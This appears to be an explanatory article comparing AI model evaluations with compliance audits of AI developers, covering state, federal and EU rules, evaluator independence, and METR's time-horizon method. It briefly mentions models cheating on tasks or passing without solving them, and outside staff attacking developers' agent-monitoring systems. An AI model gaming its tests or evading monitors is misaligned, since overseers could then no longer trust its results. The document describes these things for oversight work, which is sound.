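# Model evaluation and compliance attestation of AI companies: how they differ, and when an evaluator's ties to developers rule it out as an auditor

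## Two kinds of outside check on an AI company

Outside organisations check the companies that train the most capable AI models in two ways. In a model evaluation, an organisation tests a model to learn what it can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can prevent. In a compliance attestation, an independent auditor gathers evidence about a company's conduct over a stated period and signs a conclusion on whether the company met specified requirements, such as the promises in its own published safety plan. Machine-learning researchers developed model evaluation over the past few years, while accountants have been writing rules for attestation for decades. Companies, journalists and lawmakers often call either one an "audit", so readers can't tell from the word alone which check it refers to.

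### One release, two questions

Larkfield is a fictional developer, a company that trains frontier models (the most capable of their day). It has published a safety framework, a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Among other things, the framework requires Larkfield to test every new model for cyberattack ability before release and requires the chief risk officer to approve the release. On 1 June, Larkfield releases a model called Heron.

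Measuring how good Heron is at breaking into computer systems requires access to the model. Someone has to give it hacking tasks of graded difficulty and the tools a capable attacker would have, then count how many tasks it completes. Larkfield's minutes and sign-off forms are no use for measuring this.

Someone checking whether Larkfield ran the test and got the approval before 1 June relies mostly on minutes and forms, and doesn't need to run any hacking tasks herself. She wants the dated log of the test, proof that Larkfield tested the same version it released, and the officer's approval with a time on it. She also wants a list of every model Larkfield released that year, so that the company cannot show her only the one it handled properly.

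Either answer can be good when the other is bad. Suppose Larkfield ran the test on 20 May, Heron broke into most of the practice systems, and the officer read the results and approved the release on 28 May. Larkfield followed both rules but released a dangerous model, because neither rule sets a level of ability at which a release must stop. Now suppose Larkfield didn't run the test until 3 June, and Heron was very bad at hacking. Larkfield broke its own framework, even though the model adds little cyber risk. Someone who hears only that "Larkfield passed an outside audit" can't rule out the first case, but may well assume that they can.

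The two jobs are distinct, but an auditor sometimes needs help from people who know how to test models. If Larkfield's framework also barred the release of any model above a certain hacking score, an auditor would have to know the model's score and have some reason to believe it. Her compliance check would then depend on somebody's model evaluation.

### What the words mean

Real developers have frameworks too. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, described the basic components of such frameworks in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". By February 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had frameworks, according to METR's *Updates*, a running log of its work.

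An assessor is any outside party that examines a developer or its models. An evaluator is an assessor that tests models or judges the risks they pose. An auditor is an independent assessor that examines a company against stated requirements, which accountants call criteria, and signs a conclusion that other people may rely on. This examination is an audit.

An auditor provides assurance, which gives other people more reason to trust a company's account of itself than its word alone would. The main international standard for such work outside financial accounts, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for instance that Larkfield complied. For limited assurance, she does less work and reports only whether anything came to her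 attention that makes her believe Larkfield's account is materially wrong.

Two words in that standard, "audit" and "evaluator", can confuse a reader who comes from AI. Accountants use "audit" in its strict sense for financial statements, and the standard covers assurance engagements "other than audits or reviews of historical financial information". An accountant who checked Larkfield's approvals might therefore call the job an attestation engagement rather than an audit. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, the evaluator is whoever measures the subject against the criteria. In an attestation, that is someone other than the auditor, usually the company. Under that definition, Larkfield would be the evaluator of its own compliance, and METR would have no role.

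### The three parties to an attestation

ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, says an attestation involves a responsible party, a practitioner and users. Larkfield is the responsible party because its managers answer for what happened before 1 June and for the company's account of it. The practitioner is the auditor, who decides what evidence to gather, gathers it and signs the report. The users are the people who will act on the report without having seen the evidence, perhaps a regulator, or a hospital deciding whether to buy access to Heron. Larkfield, the users or both together may hire the auditor, but ICAEW expects the auditor to demonstrate independence in every case.

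In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of listed companies, has a standard for compliance attestation called *AT Section 601*. Before the auditor can reach a conclusion, management must accept responsibility for compliance, evaluate it, and give the auditor a written assertion about it. The auditor should reject an assertion so subjective that competent people using the same criteria would reach different answers, such as the standard's example of "very effective" internal control. By that test, "Larkfield managed cyber risk responsibly" would be unacceptable, but "Larkfield tested every model it released this year before the release date" would be specific enough. If management refuses to provide an assertion for an examination, the auditor should withdraw unless a law requires the examination.

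Under the PCAOB standard, even a clean report is not a legal determination of compliance, though lawyers may find it useful in making one.

Criteria that suit one user of a report can be useless to another. ICAEW tells auditors to accept work for unidentified users only if they can identify a typical user, because otherwise they may be unable to judge whether the criteria are suitable. It also warns that a report on a company's website may reach people who do not fully understand its purpose. This would normally apply to Larkfield, since anyone might read its report, including people who take "Larkfield complied" to mean "Heron is safe".

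A model evaluation does not need most of this apparatus. Nobody has to assert anything beforehand, and the developer need not take part. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with developers. The other three, all on the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. An auditor could not examine Larkfield's approvals without Larkfield's involvement, because the company holds the records.

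### Who does the checking

Evaluators outside government include METR, which measures what AI agents can do on a computer; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models; and SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm. Some evaluators are nonprofits and others are businesses. METR runs mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, but acknowledges using significant amounts of free model access from them. It belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations whose independence Bak-Coleman doubts in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026).

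Governments have their own testing bodies, chiefly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. These groups overlap, since the British institute both partners with METR and funds it.

Accounting and certification firms come to AI from assurance work. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the "Big Four", examine companies' accounts and controls, and firms such as Schellman assess cybersecurity and now also sell AI assurance. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), says in *Schellman CEO* that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. In her view, neither background automatically qualifies anyone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Desai has a commercial interest because her firm sells AI assurance, but her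 distinction fits the Heron case well enough. Few accountants could design the hacking tasks, and someone who designs them well may never have tested whether a company's list of releases is complete.

### How "audit" came to cover both jobs

People have confused evaluators with auditors since at least 2023. That March, METR, then a project called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center, published an account of its work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people thought METR was an auditor or planned to become one. Others thought it officially oversaw all the leading labs and would raise the alarm if it saw something worrying.

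On 30 May 2024 Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, posted a correction titled "Clarifying METR's Auditing Role". METR, she wrote, "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". She described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and nobody had formally expected its findings to inform a decision about release. Its access was also too limited for an audit. On GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary use does not show), and they never had the version that OpenAI deployed. Barnes thought METR could succeed at its top priority, the science of evaluations, without being an auditor, though she was open to more formal work as a third-party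 evaluator.

That describes METR in the spring of 2024. Since then, METR has published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, along with several outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. Another did the same at OpenAI later that year with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group. The 2024 statement is therefore not a reliable guide to METR's present position on access or publication. But none of this newer work is a signed conclusion on whether a developer followed its whole framework over a stated period.

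Meanwhile, others were using "audit" more broadly. In an early version of its safety framework, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, which concerns test results more than conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) defines the phrase in its title broadly enough to include both checking a developer's claims and evaluating its systems. There is a good argument for this definition, since someone who wants to know whether Larkfield is running acceptable risks needs both kinds of check on Heron. But under this definition, she can't tell from the word "audited" alone which check was done.

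By the autumn of 2026, public debate no longer clearly separated model evaluation from compliance attestation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give teams of outside evaluators employee-like access, and offered METR as an example. Part of their role would be to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", which is compliance work, and another part would be to help assess whether models are aligned, which is model evaluation. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, discussed the proposal using the term "AI auditors" and observed that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit. Official language has not made the distinction clearer. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the White House accord that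 six companies signed in September calls for an "independent external auditor". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a state requirement for an annual independent audit of compliance from 2028.

Accounting firms and model evaluators are both candidates to audit AI developers' compliance. While the Illinois law was still a bill, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported it, said in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* that many people expected developers to turn to the Big Four. He thought they might also choose members of the AI Evaluator Forum, such as METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to recuse itself from checking Anthropic if the independence rules for accountants applied. Whether that is right depends on what the rules forbid and which ties an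 evaluator has. The people who know best how to test frontier models often learned by working with the companies that build them. Can an organisation that tests models well and does research with their developers also audit whether those developers kept their promises?

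## Finding out which check a law or pledge requires

Which check a developer needs depends partly on the law or pledge that applies to it. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to commission a compliance attestation every year. Six companies have promised the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and the pledge's wording allows either a compliance attestation or a model evaluation. California and New York mostly require developers to publish their plans and their own risk assessments, while a European code of practice calls for outside model evaluations.

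### Illinois: an annual audit of the company's compliance

The Illinois General Assembly passed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July, but Capitol News Illinois published a photograph of the signing event on the 6th.)

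The audit duty applies to any "large frontier developer", which is a company that passes two thresholds. It must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer that passes only the first threshold has to publish some basic facts about each new model, but doesn't need a safety framework or an auditor.

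Summaries of the law give different start dates because it has two. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an auditor begin on 1 January 2028, as Wilson Sonsini and Latham & Watkins explain. If a company passes the thresholds later, it has 90 days to retain an auditor. Duties with no start date of their own begin in 2027, including the report that a developer must publish with each new model and the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

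Lawyers' notes also leave room for doubt about what the auditor examines. DLA Piper (2026) describes the duty as "third-party audits of artificial intelligence (AI) models", which sounds like a model evaluation. But the Illinois General Assembly wrote "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", and nothing in the audit clause requires anyone to test a model. "This Section" means Section 10, which covers more than the framework and less than the whole Act. Under Section 10, a large developer must:

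- write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including summaries of its risk assessments;
- send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
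- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, and the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. An auditor could therefore give a company a clean report for a year in which it hid an incident from the state, unless the company had promised in its own framework to report such incidents.

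Suppose Larkfield passes both thresholds and releases Heron on 1 June 2028. The auditor would check whether Larkfield followed the framework it wrote for itself. The Act requires the framework to cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Act doesn't set the capability thresholds, so Larkfield could release a dangerous Heron and still get a clean report.

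One of the duties does require the auditor to know something about the model's abilities. If Larkfield announces that Heron adds little cyber risk, and the statement is materially false, Larkfield may have broken Section 10, which the auditor has to check. However, the Act excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The auditor could therefore look at the test results Larkfield had when it made the announcement and ask an expert whether they supported it, without anyone rerunning the tests.

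The Illinois Act requires an outside compliance attestation, but only disclosure about outside model evaluation. A developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", and its report on each new model must say how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently meet the reporting requirement by stating that none were involved.

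### Who may perform the Illinois audit

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm can qualify without having these experts on its permanent staff if it has worked with them under contract. An evaluator such as METR already has the experts, but competence "to perform the audit" should also include auditing skills that it may never have needed.

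The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, accountants usually use that phrase for the rules on auditing financial statements, so it fits a check on AI safety plans poorly. The Act doesn't name an attestation standard or specify whether the auditor should give reasonable or limited assurance. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both describe the result as an Illinois audit. Anyone commissioning one should settle the standard and the level of assurance in the contract.

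Under the main conflict-of-interest rule, a developer may not retain an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". Accountants ordinarily use the term for holdings such as shares and debt, and on that reading the ban would stop Larkfield from hiring a firm that owns Larkfield stock. It would not cover research ties between an evaluator and a developer, meaning joint studies, shared methods, advisory work or privileged research access. Free use of a company's models is harder to classify, because it is worth money but gives the evaluator no stake in the company.

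Two other phrases might cover research ties. The Act requires the audit to be "independent", another word it doesn't define. A court or the attorney general could decide that an organisation that helped Larkfield design its hacking test is not independent when it checks Larkfield's use of that test. The reference to auditing standards could have a similar effect, since accountants' standards have their own independence requirements. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is safe enough for a developer to rely on when choosing an auditor, or for a critic who wants to disqualify one.

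The Act also requires the audit report to explain how the auditor handles conflicts of interest and to disclose any that the "personnel involved in the audit" have. Read literally, this covers the individuals who work on the audit. An auditor whose lead partner used to work at Larkfield would presumably have to disclose that, but it is less clear whether the auditor would have to disclose a research programme it runs with Larkfield through other staff. Section 10 does not stop a developer from hiring the same organisation to evaluate its models in May and audit its compliance the following January. It also sets no waiting period for former advisers and no limit on how many years one auditor may serve.

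### What the Illinois auditor sees, and what everyone else sees

The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. For Heron, that should cover the dated test log, the officer's approval and the full list of releases. The clause doesn't mention staff interviews or access to the model. Its list is open-ended, so an auditor could argue for both, but she would do better to get them written into the contract before she starts.

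In return, the developer may impose security measures, such as making the auditor work on its premises or restricting her from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing materials. These limits make sense when the materials describe how to get around a model's safeguards, but they could leave the auditor with very little in her own files to support her signed conclusion if someone challenges it.

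The auditor's report must state whether the company "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements if she has any. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, name the people who worked on the audit, and describe their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. The Act doesn't specify how long a period each audit should cover or when the auditor must finish. A developer has to "annually retain" an auditor from 2028, so the first report could easily arrive in 2029.

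Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Section 10 does not give the state a right to see the full report. The agency and the attorney general may request access, but the clause that allows this provides for the report "with redactions". Another part of the Act may cause confusion because it exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. The drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one, for instance through a lawsuit or because a company volunteered it.

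The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years.

A developer that fails to have the audit done, fails to publish what the Act requires, or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers, and trivial for the largest developers. Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty section applies to developers and sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

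### The White House accord: an auditor or an evaluator

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord's commitments are voluntary.

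*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord. A company first sets up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team then checks that the controls operate as intended. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" also assesses whether the controls are working, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems. Because the external reviewer can be an evaluator, a company could meet the commitment by hiring an organisation that has never performed an attestation. Press reports that mention only an "external auditor" omit this option.

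What the assessor must check is as open as the choice of assessor. Suppose one of Larkfield's controls is a system that monitors Heron for attempts to break into other computers. An evaluator could test it by staging such attempts and counting how many it misses. An auditor could check whether it ran all year and whether anyone read its alerts and acted on them. Both would be assessing whether the control works, but the system could pass one check and fail the other. Neither check would establish whether Larkfield followed its whole safety framework, which is closer to what Illinois requires.

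The accord also has no test of independence. Desai objects that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how companies should handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could fulfil the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Her firm would gain from stricter rules, but Mascellino's description of the accord gives no reason to doubt her on this point. Mascellino writes that the assessor's findings go to the board committee and doesn't mention a public report. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

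The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The published list also names SpaceX instead of xAI.

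Under these dates, an auditor may be hired a month before the standards she would normally measure the company against have to exist. A company in a hurry might ask her to help write them, and she would then be assessing controls she had helped to shape. The accord does not prohibit this, but Desai describes a similar case, saying that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls under review. A company that also expects to need an Illinois audit in 2028 should be especially careful, because advice that seems harmless in January 2027 could become a reason not to use the same firm a year later.

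### California and New York: publish your own assessments

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Illinois, which requires independent verification, with California, New York and the European Union, whose laws generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Like the Illinois Act, it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing each new model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 53, a developer may hire an outside evaluator, an auditor, both or neither, as long as what it publishes is accurate.

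New York's RAISE Act, as amended, imposes similar duties from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Sources disagree about whether it requires an audit. Capitol News Illinois reports that New York requires a single independent audit when a developer becomes large enough to fall under the law. But Latham & Watkins writes that the Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law", and Skadden, DLA Piper and Wilson Sonsini all describe the Illinois requirement as the first of its kind in any state. The four law firms are probably right, since they advise companies on these statutes and the contrary claim is one sentence in a news story. A developer about to cross New York's threshold should still check the amended text, because it could otherwise miss a required audit.

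Californian legislators have also proposed rules for assessors. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have created a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813, also from 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Unlike Illinois's law, neither bill would have required every large developer to undergo an annual compliance audit.

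### The European code: outside evaluators for the model

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. A company can show that it meets the extra duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way.

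The code's safety chapter calls for model evaluations by adequately qualified independent external evaluators, in addition to the company's own. A company can skip the external evaluations only if its model is no riskier than a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The results go into a report for the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying law up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

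If Larkfield signed the code, the outside evaluators would test Heron but would not have to check whether Larkfield followed its framework, so their report could not replace an Illinois audit.

### Federal proposals

Congress has been considering AI legislation, including *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a non-binding discussion draft dated 2 June. A federal law could change what an Illinois audit involves, because the Illinois General Assembly let developers comply with certain federal rules instead of the state's. The emergency management agency would first have to designate the federal rules as substantially equivalent or stricter. Among other conditions, those rules must require independent third-party audits of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting. The White House accord, as Mascellino describes it, would not qualify because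 none of its four layers sets a standard for reporting incidents.

### The instruments compared

The last column of the table shows whether each instrument's wording would stop a developer from using an assessor it does joint research with.

| Instrument | Binding? | Outside check required | Would the wording catch a research tie? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes; audits from 1 January 2028 | Compliance attestation, every year | Not clearly. The explicit ban covers financial interests; "independent" might reach further |
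| White House accord | No; auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Either, so long as it assesses whether controls work | No. The assessor must be independent, but the accord does not define the word |
| California SB 53 | Yes; since January 2026 | Neither; the developer discloses any use of outside evaluators | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Yes; from January 2027 | Neither, according to most of the law firms' accounts | No |
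| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but tied to binding law | Model evaluation, with two exceptions | Possibly, through the word "independent" |

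## How an evaluation organisation tests a model

A model evaluation starts with a question that someone can test, such as "Can Heron break into a company network without human help, given the tools a skilled attacker would have?" An evaluator can build tasks for that question and work out what access is needed, which a question as broad as "Is Heron dangerous?" would not allow.

### Agreeing on the question and the access

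In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes three reasons why developers bring in outside assessors. An assessor can confirm the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, or by checking whether they measure what they should and whether the conclusions follow. It can make the evidence more robust by using its own methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. It can also supplement the developer's staff, for example by lending a biologist who designs questions for internal use.

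The Forum excludes "regulatory compliance assessments" from its report, but says an assessor may confirm whether a developer's evaluations "match internal requirements". This is close to a compliance check, but covers only one part of a safety framework. The Forum's members are the companies that outsiders assess, and the report mostly describes their current practices, so it is better evidence of what developers want from outside testers than of what the public needs from them.

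In September 2026, METR evaluated whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. The evaluation "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies (METR, 2026). METR used the model for ten business days through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model that stays on the company's computers.

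METR had more to work with when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers), a guide to running the model in OpenAI's coding tool, and answers to a questionnaire. Each can change what a tester finds. If Heron refuses a hacking task, the tester learns something about its safeguards but nothing about its skill, so she also needs a version that won't refuse. The chain of thought can help her tell whether Heron solved a task or found a way to pass without solving it.

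### Choosing tasks and a baseline

METR's best-known test uses a suite of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, which grew from 170 to 228 in January 2026. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 15 tasks that METR removed for the January version and 53 that it changed, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily get the marks without doing the work.

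METR also uses tasks that don't have a simple right answer. In one called Sunlight, the model does open-ended research and writes a report. In another, it rates the quality of conceptual arguments.

A score of 60 percent means little to a reader who doesn't know how hard the tasks are. METR therefore pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the same tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow times than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. These people are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire, rather than an experienced employee, could do in two hours.

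Evaluators can also use an earlier model as a baseline. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Such a comparison doesn't require timing people on the tasks, but it only shows that one model is better than another.

### Drawing out the model's best performance

A model can't do much on a computer without a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes the results of each action back to it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation chooses one. Testers first run the model on a small set of practice tasks, try different scaffolds, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then test it on a separate, larger set, to avoid tuning the setup to the tasks they score. The model gets six independent attempts at each task, with limits on time and on tokens,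 the chunks of text it reads and writes.

That comes to about 1,000 runs, which should take a day. In practice, machines and tasks break, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The test setup can noticeably change the result. When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the British AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. On METR's measure of ability, which the next part explains, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Most of these differences could be noise, but GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 did significantly better across tasks with Vivaria.

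A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Before accepting the marks, METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search the runs for cheating, and several people review whatever the search flags. They also check whether the model ran out of tokens before it could finish.

### Turning scores into a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed summing up all these runs in one number. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR gets it by fitting a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the original version as:

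ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a task takes humans, p is the probability that the model completes it, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more able model. The slope β is the drop in the logarithm of the odds each time the task length doubles. METR chooses the α and β that best match the model's successes and failures, and reduces the weight of large families of similar tasks so that they don't dominate the fit.

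At 50 percent the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon h is 2 to the power α/β. Putting h back into the formula gives a more convenient version:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t / h)))

Suppose Heron has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Since e^1.2 is about 3.32, Heron's chance of success is 1 / 4.32, or about 23 percent. The same formula gives 35 percent for eight-hour tasks and 77 percent for one-hour tasks. Someone who needs 80 percent reliability would have to limit Heron to tasks of about 48 minutes or less.

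A four-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works on its own. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50 percent is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. METR looked at GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who could run Heron repeatedly would therefore gain less from the extra attempts than a 50 percent success rate suggests.

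### The latest horizons, and how far to trust them

The table shows some of METR's estimates under the version of the test it introduced in January 2026. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
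| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and time horizons, the length of tasks that models can finish, are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The pace was already faster in METR's January version, which gave about 4.3 months for models released since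 2023.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes in January, mainly because METR had changed the tasks; the model was the same. The blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A safety framework rule such as "no release above a 12-hour horizon" therefore depends on the less reliable number, the level of the horizon.

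The human times are least well supported for the longest tasks, the range in which the best models now score. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

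Difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes a human either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

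None of this carries over neatly to work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for the November update, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of whether a model could choose a good research direction.

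### Interpreting the results and publishing them

The evaluator next decides how the scores bear on its original question, and it often needs evidence from the developer to do so. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on its own earlier research and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's tests of the model supplemented this evidence. Using Anthropic's scores may have been sensible, because ten business days is too short to run 212 benchmarks. But a reader who sees "independent evaluation" might assume that METR produced most of the evidence itself.

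Before publication, the developer usually checks the text for confidential material. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding with them that they would look for trade secrets and leave its conclusions alone, and it reports that it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries on its Claude models, and METR approved the final wording. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, rather than testing a model, it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's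 Risk Report* (2026).

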